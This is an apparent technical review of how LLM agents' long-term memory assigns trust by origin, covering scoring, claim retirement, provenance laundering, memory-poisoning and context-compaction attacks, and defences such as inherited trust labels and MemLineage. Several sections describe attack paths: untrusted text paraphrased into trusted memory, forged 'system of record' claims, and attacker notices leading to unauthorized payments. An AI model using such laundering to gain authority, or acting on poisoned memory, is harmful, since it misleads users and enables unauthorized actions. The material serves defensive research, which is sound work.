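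The right threshold also depends on which model judges the claims. On the same subset of claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 84% of the value claims as supported, while GPT-5 rated 62% as supported.

### Where the failures come from

An agent often learns only whether a whole task succeeded, not which entry helped or hurt. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes using that signal to score each entry with two counters. The score, Memory Worth, is the fraction of tasks that succeeded among those in which the agent retrieved the entry. He treats an entry as low-value if its score is below 0.40 after at least ten retrievals.

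In his main simulation, each of 100 entries had a known usefulness between 0 and 1. The agent drew eight at random for each of 10,000 tasks, and its chance of success was roughly their average usefulness. Memory Worth eventually ranked the entries well, reaching a rank correlation of 0.89 with true usefulness. But that took about 800 retrievals per entry, far more than a note about one customer is likely to get.

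A cost-based threshold requires a probability, so a score that only ranks entries well isn't enough. In the simulation, each entry shared the outcome with seven others, so success rates would range only from about 0.44 for a worthless entry to about 0.56 for a perfect one. Applied to these rates, the thresholds in the worked example would keep every user statement and quarantine every machine inference, regardless of quality.

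Differences in task difficulty can even reverse the ranking of entries. When Simsek made a group of useful specialist entries appear only in hard tasks, the correlation between usefulness and score fell to −0.33, so more useful entries tended to score worse. Counting only the hard tasks raised it to 0.14. He didn't vary origin, but differences in difficulty could easily distort a comparison between origins. A support agent may fall back on its own guesses mainly when neither the billing system nor the customer has an answer. Those guesses would be involved in more failures because the cases are hard, and an operator who responded by raising the threshold for machine-generated entries would be mistaking the difficulty of the cases for a fault in the guesses.

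Another problem is that entries the agent always retrieves together end up with the same score. Simsek paired an entry of usefulness 0.90 with one of 0.05, and both finished with a score of 0.49. In another simulation, with real sentences and similarity search, the score of an outdated fact about Czechoslovakia fell from 0.97 to 0.17, so the counters can detect an entry that is badly out of date. But a useless note about Python lists scored 0.77, the same as the useful note that the search kept returning with it. Checking one entry directly, for example by asking the customer whether the restart worked, avoids both problems.

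### Retiring a claim on a hint

A customer who once said she drives a blue sedan later mentions "the silver hatchback". She may have replaced the sedan, bought a second car or borrowed one. In the preprint *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, Chen and Le (2026) argue that a memory system should retire the old claim only if the new statement establishes the change without any added assumption. If the new statement is only a hint, they would attach it to the old claim as pending evidence, which in effect quarantines the hint and leaves the claim in use.

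In one test, the fast model Jev gave each of 500 pairs of statements a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it retired 93.1% of the 72 claims that had clearly changed, but also 39.2% of the 97 claims for which there was only a hint of change. It made no mistakes on 141 pairs from the same conversation in which nothing had changed. Adding a third answer for cases that need confirmation reduced retirements based on a hint to 15.5%, but detection of clear changes fell to 77.8%. Raising the original threshold to 0.65 gave nearly the same result, so the third answer mostly made the model less likely to retire any claim.

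Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the losses. The two-way version missed 5 real changes and retired 38 claims on a hint, while the three-way version missed 16 and retired 15. For user statements, the loss is 1 for a missed change and 3 for retiring a true claim. If every claim retired on a hint was still true, the total loss is 119 for the two-way version and 61 for the three-way version. For machine inferences, where the losses are 1 and 0.5, the totals are 24 and 23.5. Caution therefore nearly halves the loss for user statements but hardly changes it for machine inferences. However, the test contained only users' claims, so the totals for machine inferences assume that Jev would make the same mistakes on them.

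A threshold chosen on one sample may also fail on another. At a threshold of 0.7, Jev retired 11.3% of hinted-at claims in the main test and 26.8% of the 41 such claims in a held-out set. Chance and differences in labelling may explain part of the gap. In the main test, a majority vote of three language-model annotators decided most of the answers treated as correct. One of the researchers audited 20 of these at random and disagreed with five.

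### A rule by source that never took effect

None of these three studies compares origins. Owolabi and colleagues vary the type of claim, Chen and Le vary the strength of the evidence for a change, and Simsek applies one rule to every entry. SuperLocalMemory, a memory system for agents that can run entirely on the user's own hardware, does have a rule that depends on the source. It sets the rate at which an entry fades:

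λ_eff = λ (1 + κ(1 − τ))

λ is the normal rate of forgetting, τ is the trust in the source, and κ sets how strongly trust affects the rate. With κ = 1, an entry from a source with a trust of 0.5 fades 1.5 times as fast as one from a fully trusted source.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* that the rule never changed anything in their own system. The software called the formula for every fact, but it first looked for an author column in the table of facts, and that column was in a neighbouring table. The software therefore set every τ to 1, which reduces the formula to the ordinary λ, and raised no error. An earlier paper had presented the feature as delivered. Connecting the two tables would make the rule work for about 70% of the facts, but most of the recorded authors are opaque codes, and only 106 of 4,340 records name a readable identity.

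The system's estimates of source reliability had also stalled. After 629 observations, all 37 sources were still at 0.5, because the software had recorded every observation as half a success. Each of these adds 0.5 to both Beta counts, so it isn't neutral. In the worked example, 20 such observations would turn the inference's Beta(5,5) into Beta(15,15), and it would then need 15 confirmations to leave quarantine instead of five. They would also lower the customer's statement from 0.80 to 0.60, even though none of them was a failure. An agent that receives no feedback should leave the counts unchanged.

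These figures come from the developers' own stores, so they don't show how common such faults are. An operator can easily test for the fault by storing two identical entries under different origins and checking whether they fade at different rates.

### When a stricter machine threshold is a mistake

The argument from recovery fails when the agent can't recover the machine-generated entry. If the operator deletes chat logs after 30 days, a summary may be the only remaining record of what the customer said, and losing it does as much harm as losing her statement. A diagnosis that took the agent an hour of tests also takes a lot of work to repeat.

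Some machine inferences matter too much to drop on weak evidence. Suppose the agent notes that someone may be trying to take over the customer's phone number. If the loss from a false alarm is 1 and the loss from dropping a true warning is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. Losing the customer's statement that her plan covers Switzerland does little harm, because the agent can look up the plan, so the threshold for that statement should be close to 1. Origin is a reasonable default for setting L_lost, but the operator should override it when the content of the claim allows a better estimate.

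The starting estimates can be wrong too. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, publishes short corrections to posts when raters who usually disagree both find them helpful. In 2025, X let AI systems write notes, with separate entry rules. Developers who use its interface must enrol as AI Note Writers, and Tech Edition's *X introduces AI bots to help write Community Notes* (2025) adds that bots could at first write only where users had requested a note, and had to earn the right to do so. However, all notes must meet the same standard to be displayed. PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose community notes* quotes X's promise that AI notes will be "held to the same standard as human notes".

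A stricter threshold for machine entries would probably have done harm on Community Notes. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the think tank R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) analysed 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. Starting machine entries at 0.5 with a threshold of 0.667 would have quarantined all the AI notes, although they did better than the human notes.

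That comparison doesn't show that AI notes are more accurate in general. Notes can be helpful without being accurate, only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes reached a verdict, and just 24 AI accounts, admitted under criteria X hasn't published, wrote all the AI notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, and that quality varied between bots. That variation is a reason to base the rule on each writer's record. Purnell similarly suggests sending the scarce raters first to notes by writers who have done well before.

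### Wikipedia's stricter rule

English Wikipedia treats machine-written text more harshly than human-written text. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* calls a speedy deletion criterion, "LLM-generated pages without human review", the most important provision on AI text. An administrator can apply it without the usual seven-day discussion. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, one sufficient sign is a leftover chatbot phrase such as "Here is your article about…". A person who leaves that in probably hasn't read the text, so the rule targets missing review as well as machine authorship.

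The justification is mostly about time and effort. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that people can generate bogus text quickly, so Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly. A bad page takes up a good deal of volunteers' time, while a deleted page is easy to generate again.

Wikipedia also acts on a contributor's record. Once editors have established that a user has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows them to revert that user's edits to existing pages without review. This will remove some correct edits, which makes sense only if checking every edit would take more effort than the correct ones are worth. The removal works like quarantine, because an editor may restore the text after checking that the cited sources support it and making any needed revisions.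 One such review is enough for promotion, whereas the inference in the worked example needed five confirmations. A check against the sources tests the claim itself, so it should count for far more than one occasion when a fix happened to work.

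## How the record of origin is lost, and how it can be kept

Every rule described so far, from trust weights to demotion thresholds, depends on an entry's recorded origin. Software can treat an entry with caution if its origin is missing, but a false origin can lead the software to trust the entry more than it should. Laundering of origin is any change that makes an entry from a weak source look as if it came from a stronger one. An ordinary summary can do this, even without an attacker.

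### Three forms of laundering

In the June preprint *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) distinguishes three ways the record of origin can be lost: the agent summarizes untrusted text, a trusted tool repeats such text, or several entries that look independent come from one source. The forum post about the customer's plan can lose its record of origin in all three ways.

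Suppose the agent reads the post, makes a note of it, and later consolidates its notes:

| Step | Stored text | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|
| Public post | "They dropped Switzerland from that plan in January." | Public forum |
| Agent's note | "A forum user says Switzerland left the plan in January." | Agent's own write |
| Consolidated fact | "The customer's plan has not covered Switzerland since January." | Agent's own write |

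The post may well be right, but nobody has checked it, and "that plan" may mean an older version of hers. The note's text still mentions the forum user, but the consolidated fact omits both the user and the ambiguity about the plan. A rule that ranks the agent's own records above forum posts will now rank that fact higher.

Suppose a support worker pastes the same post into a case note. When the agent calls the operator's case-notes tool, the post comes back from an authenticated company system, although a stranger wrote it.

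The agent then has the post, its own fact and the case note, which all agree. If forum posts are right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the starting odds are even, the post alone gives a probability of 60%. Counting the three entries as independent would raise it to 77%, even though the agent has no new evidence.

### What consolidation does to a hedged remark

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested the agent's own summaries with memory software that developers use. The preprint, also from June, is by one independent researcher and uses an artificial task in which an agent must grant a request for access, deny it or escalate it to a person. Alice is only entitled to view files, but somebody has casually remarked that she was promoted to admin.

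Kwon gave five phrasings of this remark to two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and to a control store that keeps each message word for word. Both products turned all five into a flat statement that Alice is an admin, while the control store changed none. Kwon then tried four language models as the extractor inside Mem0, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings. The loss of the hedge therefore seems to come from consolidation by language models in general, not from one product or model.

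Zep did somewhat better. In a test with twelve people's names, it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did turn 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody into flat facts. It also kept the original message, so anyone who doubted a new fact could check it.

Consolidation removes both the source and the hedge, and either loss might explain why an agent believes the result. To separate them, Kwon put the false claim straight into the prompts of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B) and varied the wording:

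| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted, range across models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47% to 81% |
| The same, attributed to a forged "system of record" | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test, so it doesn't predict how often a real agent would go wrong. The contrast between the rows is more informative because it shows that models followed confident wording whatever source it named. Only Haiku gave much less weight to a claim attributed to a user. The three models that Kwon tested also denied Alice's legitimate requests when she was an admin but the memory confidently called her a viewer.

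Source labels did shift the answer in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, but those models were given two contradictory entries, whereas Kwon's were given only one claim. A label may help a model choose between conflicting claims without making it less likely to rely on a claim when it has no other.

Hedges also differ in strength. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. Four of the five models granted 81% of requests, the same share as for the flat claim, and Llama granted 68%. Kwon read the models' reasons for granting requests and found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt. Sonnet noted the doubt in 18 of 19 cases but granted the request anyway. A newer and stronger model, GPT-5.4, granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay, so part of this weakness may disappear as models improve.

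### A warning tag, an order to distrust and a second source

An operator could leave the stored fact alone and add a warning that it is unverified. In Kwon's test with Mem0, agents wrongly granted 72% of requests without the warning and 28% to 52% with it, depending on the model. Sonnet did worst in that test but best in another test of the same task, with 18%, while the warning had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. When the memory was correct, the warning led four of the five models to escalate some requests they should have decided themselves. Haiku escalated 74% of them.

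A direct order not to trust the memory eliminated the wrong grants, but only by stopping the agents from using the memory at all. When the memory was correct, all five models still escalated every request.

A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance, and the models decided every request correctly and escalated none. They followed the directory even when they weren't told to distrust the memory, so the improvement came from the extra evidence. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one might be out of date too. Still, the result agrees with Bronder's finding that a lookup helps more than a label.

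### A remark that was once true

Kwon also tested a case with no attacker, in which a true statement becomes outdated. Someone mentions that Alice is an admin, and she later loses the role. When a message in the same session reported the change, both products updated the memory, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, in all four sessions tested, both products kept the statement that Alice had been promoted. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

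Even a perfect record of origin wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because the speaker was honest and well informed. The entry needed a date and the speaker's original wording. The same applies to the customer who said last March that her plan covered Switzerland. "In March, the customer recalled that her plan covered Switzerland" gives the agent a reason to check the bill, while "The customer's plan covers Switzerland" doesn't.

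Memory software can keep hedges, attributions and signs of age. When Kwon instructed the extraction model to preserve them, wrong grants on the hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The system still stored all five facts, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. This fix therefore doesn't protect against somebody who writes a confident lie, because the lie is already confident before consolidation.

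### How often origin disappears

Kwon's scenarios are few and deliberately simple. *When Memory Becomes Authority*, an August preprint by Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports a larger test with 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers call it "authority collapse" when the stored memory permits more than its source did. For example, a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle might become a fact in the user's profile.

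The experiment combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other avoided it by storing none of the claims. On average, the systems gave 17.8% of the claims too much authority, kept 8.2% with their source, and omitted 74.0%. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged these outcomes.

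The 17.8% rate looks milder than Kwon's results mainly because the systems stored so few of the claims. About 68% of the claims they did store gained authority. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate, 5.2%, but it still gave extra authority to 46% of the claims it stored.

Zhan and colleagues then told the systems which claim to keep. The share of claims stored rose to 83.5%, and 55.8% of all claims gained authority. A further instruction to preserve the speaker, uncertainty and endorsement cut the share that gained authority to 9.9%, while the share stored barely changed. Better instructions therefore prevent most of these gains in authority, but about one stored claim in eight still has too much.

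In a July 2026 preprint, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues report even higher rates. They counted how often a consolidated memory presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The rate was 95.8% to 100% on scenarios built from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The models that wrote the memories were mostly small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for helpful memories without mentioning trust, so these rates may not hold for better models with better prompts.

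Counting only successful attacks would have hidden the problem. With one 3-billion-parameter model, consolidation laundered 99% of the outside text, but only 8.3% of attacks led to the unauthorised action. The laundered entries were still in memory, where a different model, or the same model handling a later request, might have acted on them.

The record of origin can also be lost within a single long conversation. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, agent software often replaces the earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message.

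That is dangerous when a program reads the user's request to decide what an agent may do. In one banking test, the user had named a payee, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

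### Fixing origin when the entry is written

The remedy has two parts. The software, and not the language model, records an entry's origin from the channel it arrives on. Any entry derived from others then inherits the lowest trust among its parents. Xu and colleagues apply this rule to each claim q in a memory:

trust(q) ≤ min { trust(o) : o supports q }

Here o is an original observation, such as a message or a web page. If the agent writes a note from the forum post and then a consolidated fact from the note, neither can have more trust than a public post.

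The rule covers tools too. In Louck's system, a tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. A billing system could be on that list, but a case-notes system into which staff paste forum posts shouldn't be unless it marks the pasted text.

Parent links show that the agent's fact and its source are the same evidence when both entries share one root. A pasted case note has no parent link, so the software can only mark it as untrusted and avoid counting it as confirmation.

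An inherited label is only an upper limit on trust, because the model may have misread the parent. In the earlier example, consolidation turned the customer's wish for Swiss coverage into a fact about her plan.

The label also has to exist outside the text, where a model can't rewrite it. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim and asked for a task that needed it. In half the cases, the source permitted the action, and in the other half it didn't:

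| What the model received | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models couldn't distinguish the two cases. A description helped a little, consistent with Kwon's results. Stating explicitly what the entry may be used for helped far more.

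Fei and colleagues protect the most important text, the user's messages, from rewriting. Their software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival and keeps the message unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the program that sets permissions reads only the tagged messages. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded. However, the software counts text that a user pastes as hers, so it would attribute a pasted chatbot answer to her instead of the chatbot.

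### What Louck's model checker verified

Louck tries to prove that such a system is safe. The proof uses three labels, in ascending order of trust: untrusted, agent and trusted. Web pages and other outside content are untrusted, the user and approved tools are trusted, and the agent's own notes are labelled agent unless they derive from untrusted text. An untrusted entry cannot justify a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings.

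An untrusted entry can gain authority only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user approves the action. Parties count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and no shared data source. The user's approval works once, for one exact action, so approval to pay one account can't cover a payment to another. If the customer asks the operator to add a roaming package that the agent found on a forum, the agent could ask her to approve that package at that price. A price from the billing system doesn't need her approval, because it comes from a trusted tool.

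A model checker is a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. Louck's model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. The checker produced three results:

- If the system judges an entry by its content, or by a parent link that rewriting can break, an attack succeeds in three steps: write untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the system doesn't record origin when it writes the entry, it also permits an unsafe action.
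- If the system fixes origin at write time and follows the rule for raising trust, none of the 3,270 reachable states violates the safety condition.

The checker also confirmed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, but has not proved it by machine.

The third result is narrow. The model allows an action only when the safety condition holds, so every action in it is safe by definition. The checker also verifies that no paraphrase can change the label beforehand. But a paraphrase in the model edits an existing entry and leaves its origin field in place, whereas a real agent writes a new entry, and the software has to work out which earlier entries the agent used. Louck acknowledges that tracking which value an agent used is unfinished work, and that a supporting study relied on text matching, which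 an attacker could evade.

The proof also assumes that the system labels every channel correctly, that confirming parties are independent, and that attackers can't reach the user's approval channel. Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controlled some of the trusted parties. When two controlled parties shared a data source, the attack succeeded 67% of the time if the system only counted them, and never if it checked for the shared source. When the two parties were independent, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with or without that check, but requiring three confirmations stopped it.

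In a benchmark with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with Louck's system. When Louck removed the rule for raising trust, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The rule therefore restores much of the usefulness that strict labels would take away. Louck designed both the defence and most of the attacks, though the system also blocked four attacks taken from other publications.

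For the support agent, the biggest gap is that the guarantee covers actions but not answers. The system allows the agent to tell the customer that she has Swiss roaming, even if the claim came from a forum, because doing so changes no setting and moves no money. Louck reports that untrusted memories often influenced answers under every defence tested.

### MemLineage's weighted links

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a preprint from May, describes a system that cryptographically signs every entry and links it to its parents, the entries that were in the model's input when the model wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new text. A second language model can estimate the weights.

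The system gives each entry a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new entry takes the highest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the forum post has a weight of 0.8 in the agent's note, and a message from the customer has a weight of 0.1. With τ = 0.3, only the forum post exceeds the threshold, so the note takes its level.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link's weight exceeds the threshold. This condition is harder to meet in long chains. In their scripted example, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before it, so the next four weights are 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the label through four rewrites but loses it at the fifth, so they recommend 0.1 for chains of that length.

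If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the system labels the new entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou argue that the software shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor. They concede that an attacker can avoid the untrusted label by pushing every weight below the threshold, and that an operator can choose to label these entries untrusted by default instead. That default seems safer for entries that may lead to payments, because failing to find a parent isn't evidence that the text is sound.

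In a scripted test, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack tested. Signatures alone stopped only one, because an agent's signature is valid even on its own summary that hides the untrusted origin of the content. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex made the planted call in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage.

Louck reports that laundering attacks on systems of this type succeed 47% of the time. That figure comes from Louck's own re-implementation, in which rewriting breaks the parent link, so it isn't a test of Ouyang and Hou's software. MemLineage also has a simple mode that gives every entry in the model's input a weight of 1. In that mode, the agent's summary couldn't lose its link to the forum post.

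In Louck's version, changing the default to treat entries of unclear origin as untrusted cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to zero. But attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

### Whether distrust spreads through the whole store

A critic could object that inherited distrust only grows. If one untrusted parent makes an entry untrusted, and agents keep merging old entries into new ones, most of the store will eventually be untrusted and the label will no longer be useful.

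Suppose a summary is trusted only if all its sources are, 10% of entries are untrusted, and each summary draws on ten entries at random. The chance that all ten are trusted is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so 65% of the summaries are untrusted. If each summary in a second round draws on ten from the first, nearly all of the second round is untrusted.

Zhan and colleagues tested giving every memory the least permissive label of any source in the same conversation. The models then took the prohibited action in 5.1% of cases, but the permitted one also in only 5.1%. With a correct label for each claim, they took the prohibited action in 5.8% of cases and the permitted one in 53.9%.

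The damage came from labelling whole conversations, and labelling each claim by its own support avoids most of it. Consolidation might produce the entry "The customer prefers email, and her plan has not covered Switzerland since January." With a single label, the whole entry inherits the forum's low trust. If each claim has its own label, only the claim about Switzerland inherits that low trust, while the preference keeps the trust of a user statement. In the arithmetic above, a claim that rests on two entries instead of ten has an 81% chance of staying trusted.

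To label each claim, software must find its support, and it can make mistakes. Zhan and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to pick the message behind each stored memory, and software then labelled the memory by the speaker's role. The labels matched the reference for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. In a complete run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and completed legitimate tasks went from 139 of 350 to 140. Zhan and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to mislead the labelling model.

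Distrust also does less harm if it restricts only some uses. An agent can mention the forum post to the customer as an unconfirmed report, or use it as a reason to look up the bill, without changing her plan because of it. The agent can ask her to approve important actions, but frequent requests would annoy her and might lead her to approve without reading. Neither Louck nor Xu and colleagues measured that burden over time.

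Missing records cause a similar problem. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance data, their system treated the affected entries as unknown. No unauthorised action got through, but the success rate for legitimate ones fell to 81%. When they instead forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. An operator who isn't sure where an entry came from should therefore leave its origin blank rather than guess.

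### Text that arrives without a record

None of this helps with a web page that was already machine-written when the agent found it. A detector estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into the choice of words, so that a matching test can find it later. A watermark can identify only text from models that use one, and rewriting can weaken it, so finding no watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

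The share of a detector's flags that are wrong matters most to an operator, and it depends on how common machine-written text is in the source. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 90% of machine-written posts and 5% of human ones. On a forum where 20% of posts are machine-written, 82% of the flagged posts are machine-written. On a forum where only 2% of posts are, that share falls to 27%, so most of the flagged posts are by people. The operator also has to measure the detector's two rates on its own kind of text and on current models, because results on long essays by an older model may not hold for short forum posts by a newer one.

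There is a limit that no detector can overcome. Fei and colleagues prove that a program reading only text cannot separate legitimate records from forged ones better than the two kinds of text differ. The same argument applies to human and machine authorship:

share of machine text flagged − share of human text flagged ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.3 and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of human posts, no detector can catch more than 35% of machine posts. D shrinks as models write more like people.

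A detector also has to be run on the original page, before consolidation. Once a model has reworded the entries, a detector may flag the customer's own statements as machine-written, because the wording is the model's even though the claims came from the customer.

Even a correct verdict identifies only the kind of author. It doesn't show which model wrote the page, what text that model had been given, or whether anybody checked the result. The agent can still record that it found the text on a public web page and mark the author as unknown.

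## What happens when an agent reads back its own conclusions

An agent doesn't need outside pages to fill its knowledge base with machine-written text, because it can do that by storing its own answers. Suppose the mobile operator's agent saves a note after every chat:

1. The customer asks about Switzerland, and the agent retrieves her statement from last March, "My plan covers Switzerland."
2. The agent tells her that the plan covers Switzerland.
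3. It stores the answer as a new entry, "The customer's plan covers Switzerland."
4. She asks again before her next trip. The search returns both entries, the agent gives the same answer, and it stores that answer too.

In a self-reading loop, the agent reads in later chats what it wrote in earlier ones. After four such chats, the knowledge base holds five entries that agree, and the agent wrote four of them.

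### Why the extra entries add no evidence

An entry is evidence for a claim only if the agent would have been less likely to write it had the claim been false. Here the agent wrote its notes because it had read the customer's statement, and it would have written the same notes if her statement had been wrong:

P(note | statement, covered) / P(note | statement, not covered) = 1

The four notes leave the odds at 4 to 1, as the copies of her statement did in the earlier calculation. An agent that counted all five entries as independent would put the odds at 1,024 to 1.

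A note adds evidence if the agent consulted something new, such as the bill. A model's general knowledge can also count as evidence, but only once. If a model learned a country's capital in training, recording its answer in ten notes adds no more evidence than recording it in one. General knowledge can't support a note about the terms of this customer's plan, because no model learned them in training.

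Asking the agent to reconsider also fails as a check. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored memories mislead agents, the question "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10% to 28%, depending on the memory system. The agents mostly became more committed to answers that a misleading memory had shaped. With Mem0, one of the memory systems, they were right in 70% of cases when the search returned only the factual evidence, 36% when it also returned a conflicting memory, and 6% when it returned only the conflicting memory.

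### A store that nobody prunes

In the September preprint *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured where this loop leads if nobody ever removes an entry. They invented companies and gave each a figure, such as a quarterly revenue of 28.35 million, and a false version of it that differed by one digit, such as 28.36 million. The store began with ten entries about one figure, of which either one or nine were false. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight entries at random, a model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store.

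Such a store is append-only, which limits the share of entries that can be false. If it starts with one true entry and adds only false ones, 159 of its 160 entries (99.4%) are false at the end. The true entry is still there but hard to find. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the true figure in 13% to 23% of single answers. When they answered each question eight times from separate draws, they gave the true figure at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. A drop in accuracy can therefore overstate how much true information such a store has lost.

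### The copy function

Chen and colleagues summarise a model's behaviour in this loop with a copy function, the probability that the model asserts a falsehood given the share of retrieved entries that are false. They didn't fit it to the outcomes but counted how often each model gave a false answer after reading a given number of false entries. These are the rates for four of their five models, over 44 topics:

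| Model | 1 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |

The fifth, Qwen3 8B, almost never met a single false entry among eight, because its stores stayed mostly false.

The researchers replaced each model with its copy function and simulated the loop. For every model, the simulated share of runs that ended at least half false was within 9 percentage points of the real share. The simulation was this accurate only when the rates came from enough topics. With rates from three topics, it predicted that Gemma's stores would end mostly false in 9% of runs, but the real figure was 68%.

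### Deriving the threshold

In a store with few false entries, whether the false share f tends to grow depends on c, the agent's chance of repeating a falsehood after reading exactly one false entry. This chance is one point on the copy function. Let k be the number of entries the agent retrieves.

1. The agent reads k × f false entries on average. When f is small, that nearly always means none or one, so the chance of reading one is about k × f.
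2. If it reads none, it has no falsehood to copy. If it reads one, it repeats it with probability c. The chance that the next entry is false is therefore about k × f × c.
3. The false share tends to rise if the next entry is more likely to be false than a typical existing one, which means k × f × c > f.
4. Dividing both sides by k × f gives c > 1/k.

Chen and colleagues give the same threshold for a store that gains one entry per step and loses none. With eight retrieved entries, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%.

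To see both sides of it, take a store of ten notes about the customer's plan, one of them false, and assume that each false note among the eight retrieved adds the same chance c of a false answer. At c = 5%, the next note is false with probability 8 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 4%, well below the current share of 10%. At c = 25%, the probability is 20%. The expected false share then develops as follows:

| Notes added | c = 5% | c = 12.5% | c = 25% |
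|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 19.1% |

Even at 5%, the agent writes some new false notes. It just writes true ones faster.

The threshold falls as the agent retrieves more entries, to 6.7% with 15, because the agent reads each false entry more often. But a false entry may also be less persuasive among 14 true ones than among three, so the lower threshold alone doesn't show that an agent should retrieve less. Among stores that began 10% false, the share that ended mostly false was 53% when the agent retrieved eight entries, 23% with four, 40% with two and zero with one. With 30 runs for each setting, these results are too uneven to support a rule.

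### Mostly clean or mostly false

The expected share in the table is an average over many runs, and single runs look very different. In two runs with Gemma, the store began with nine false entries out of ten, and the model's first draw contained seven false entries out of eight. In one run the model then gave the true answer, and 148 of the 150 entries added by the end were true. In the other it gave the false answer, and none of the added entries were true.

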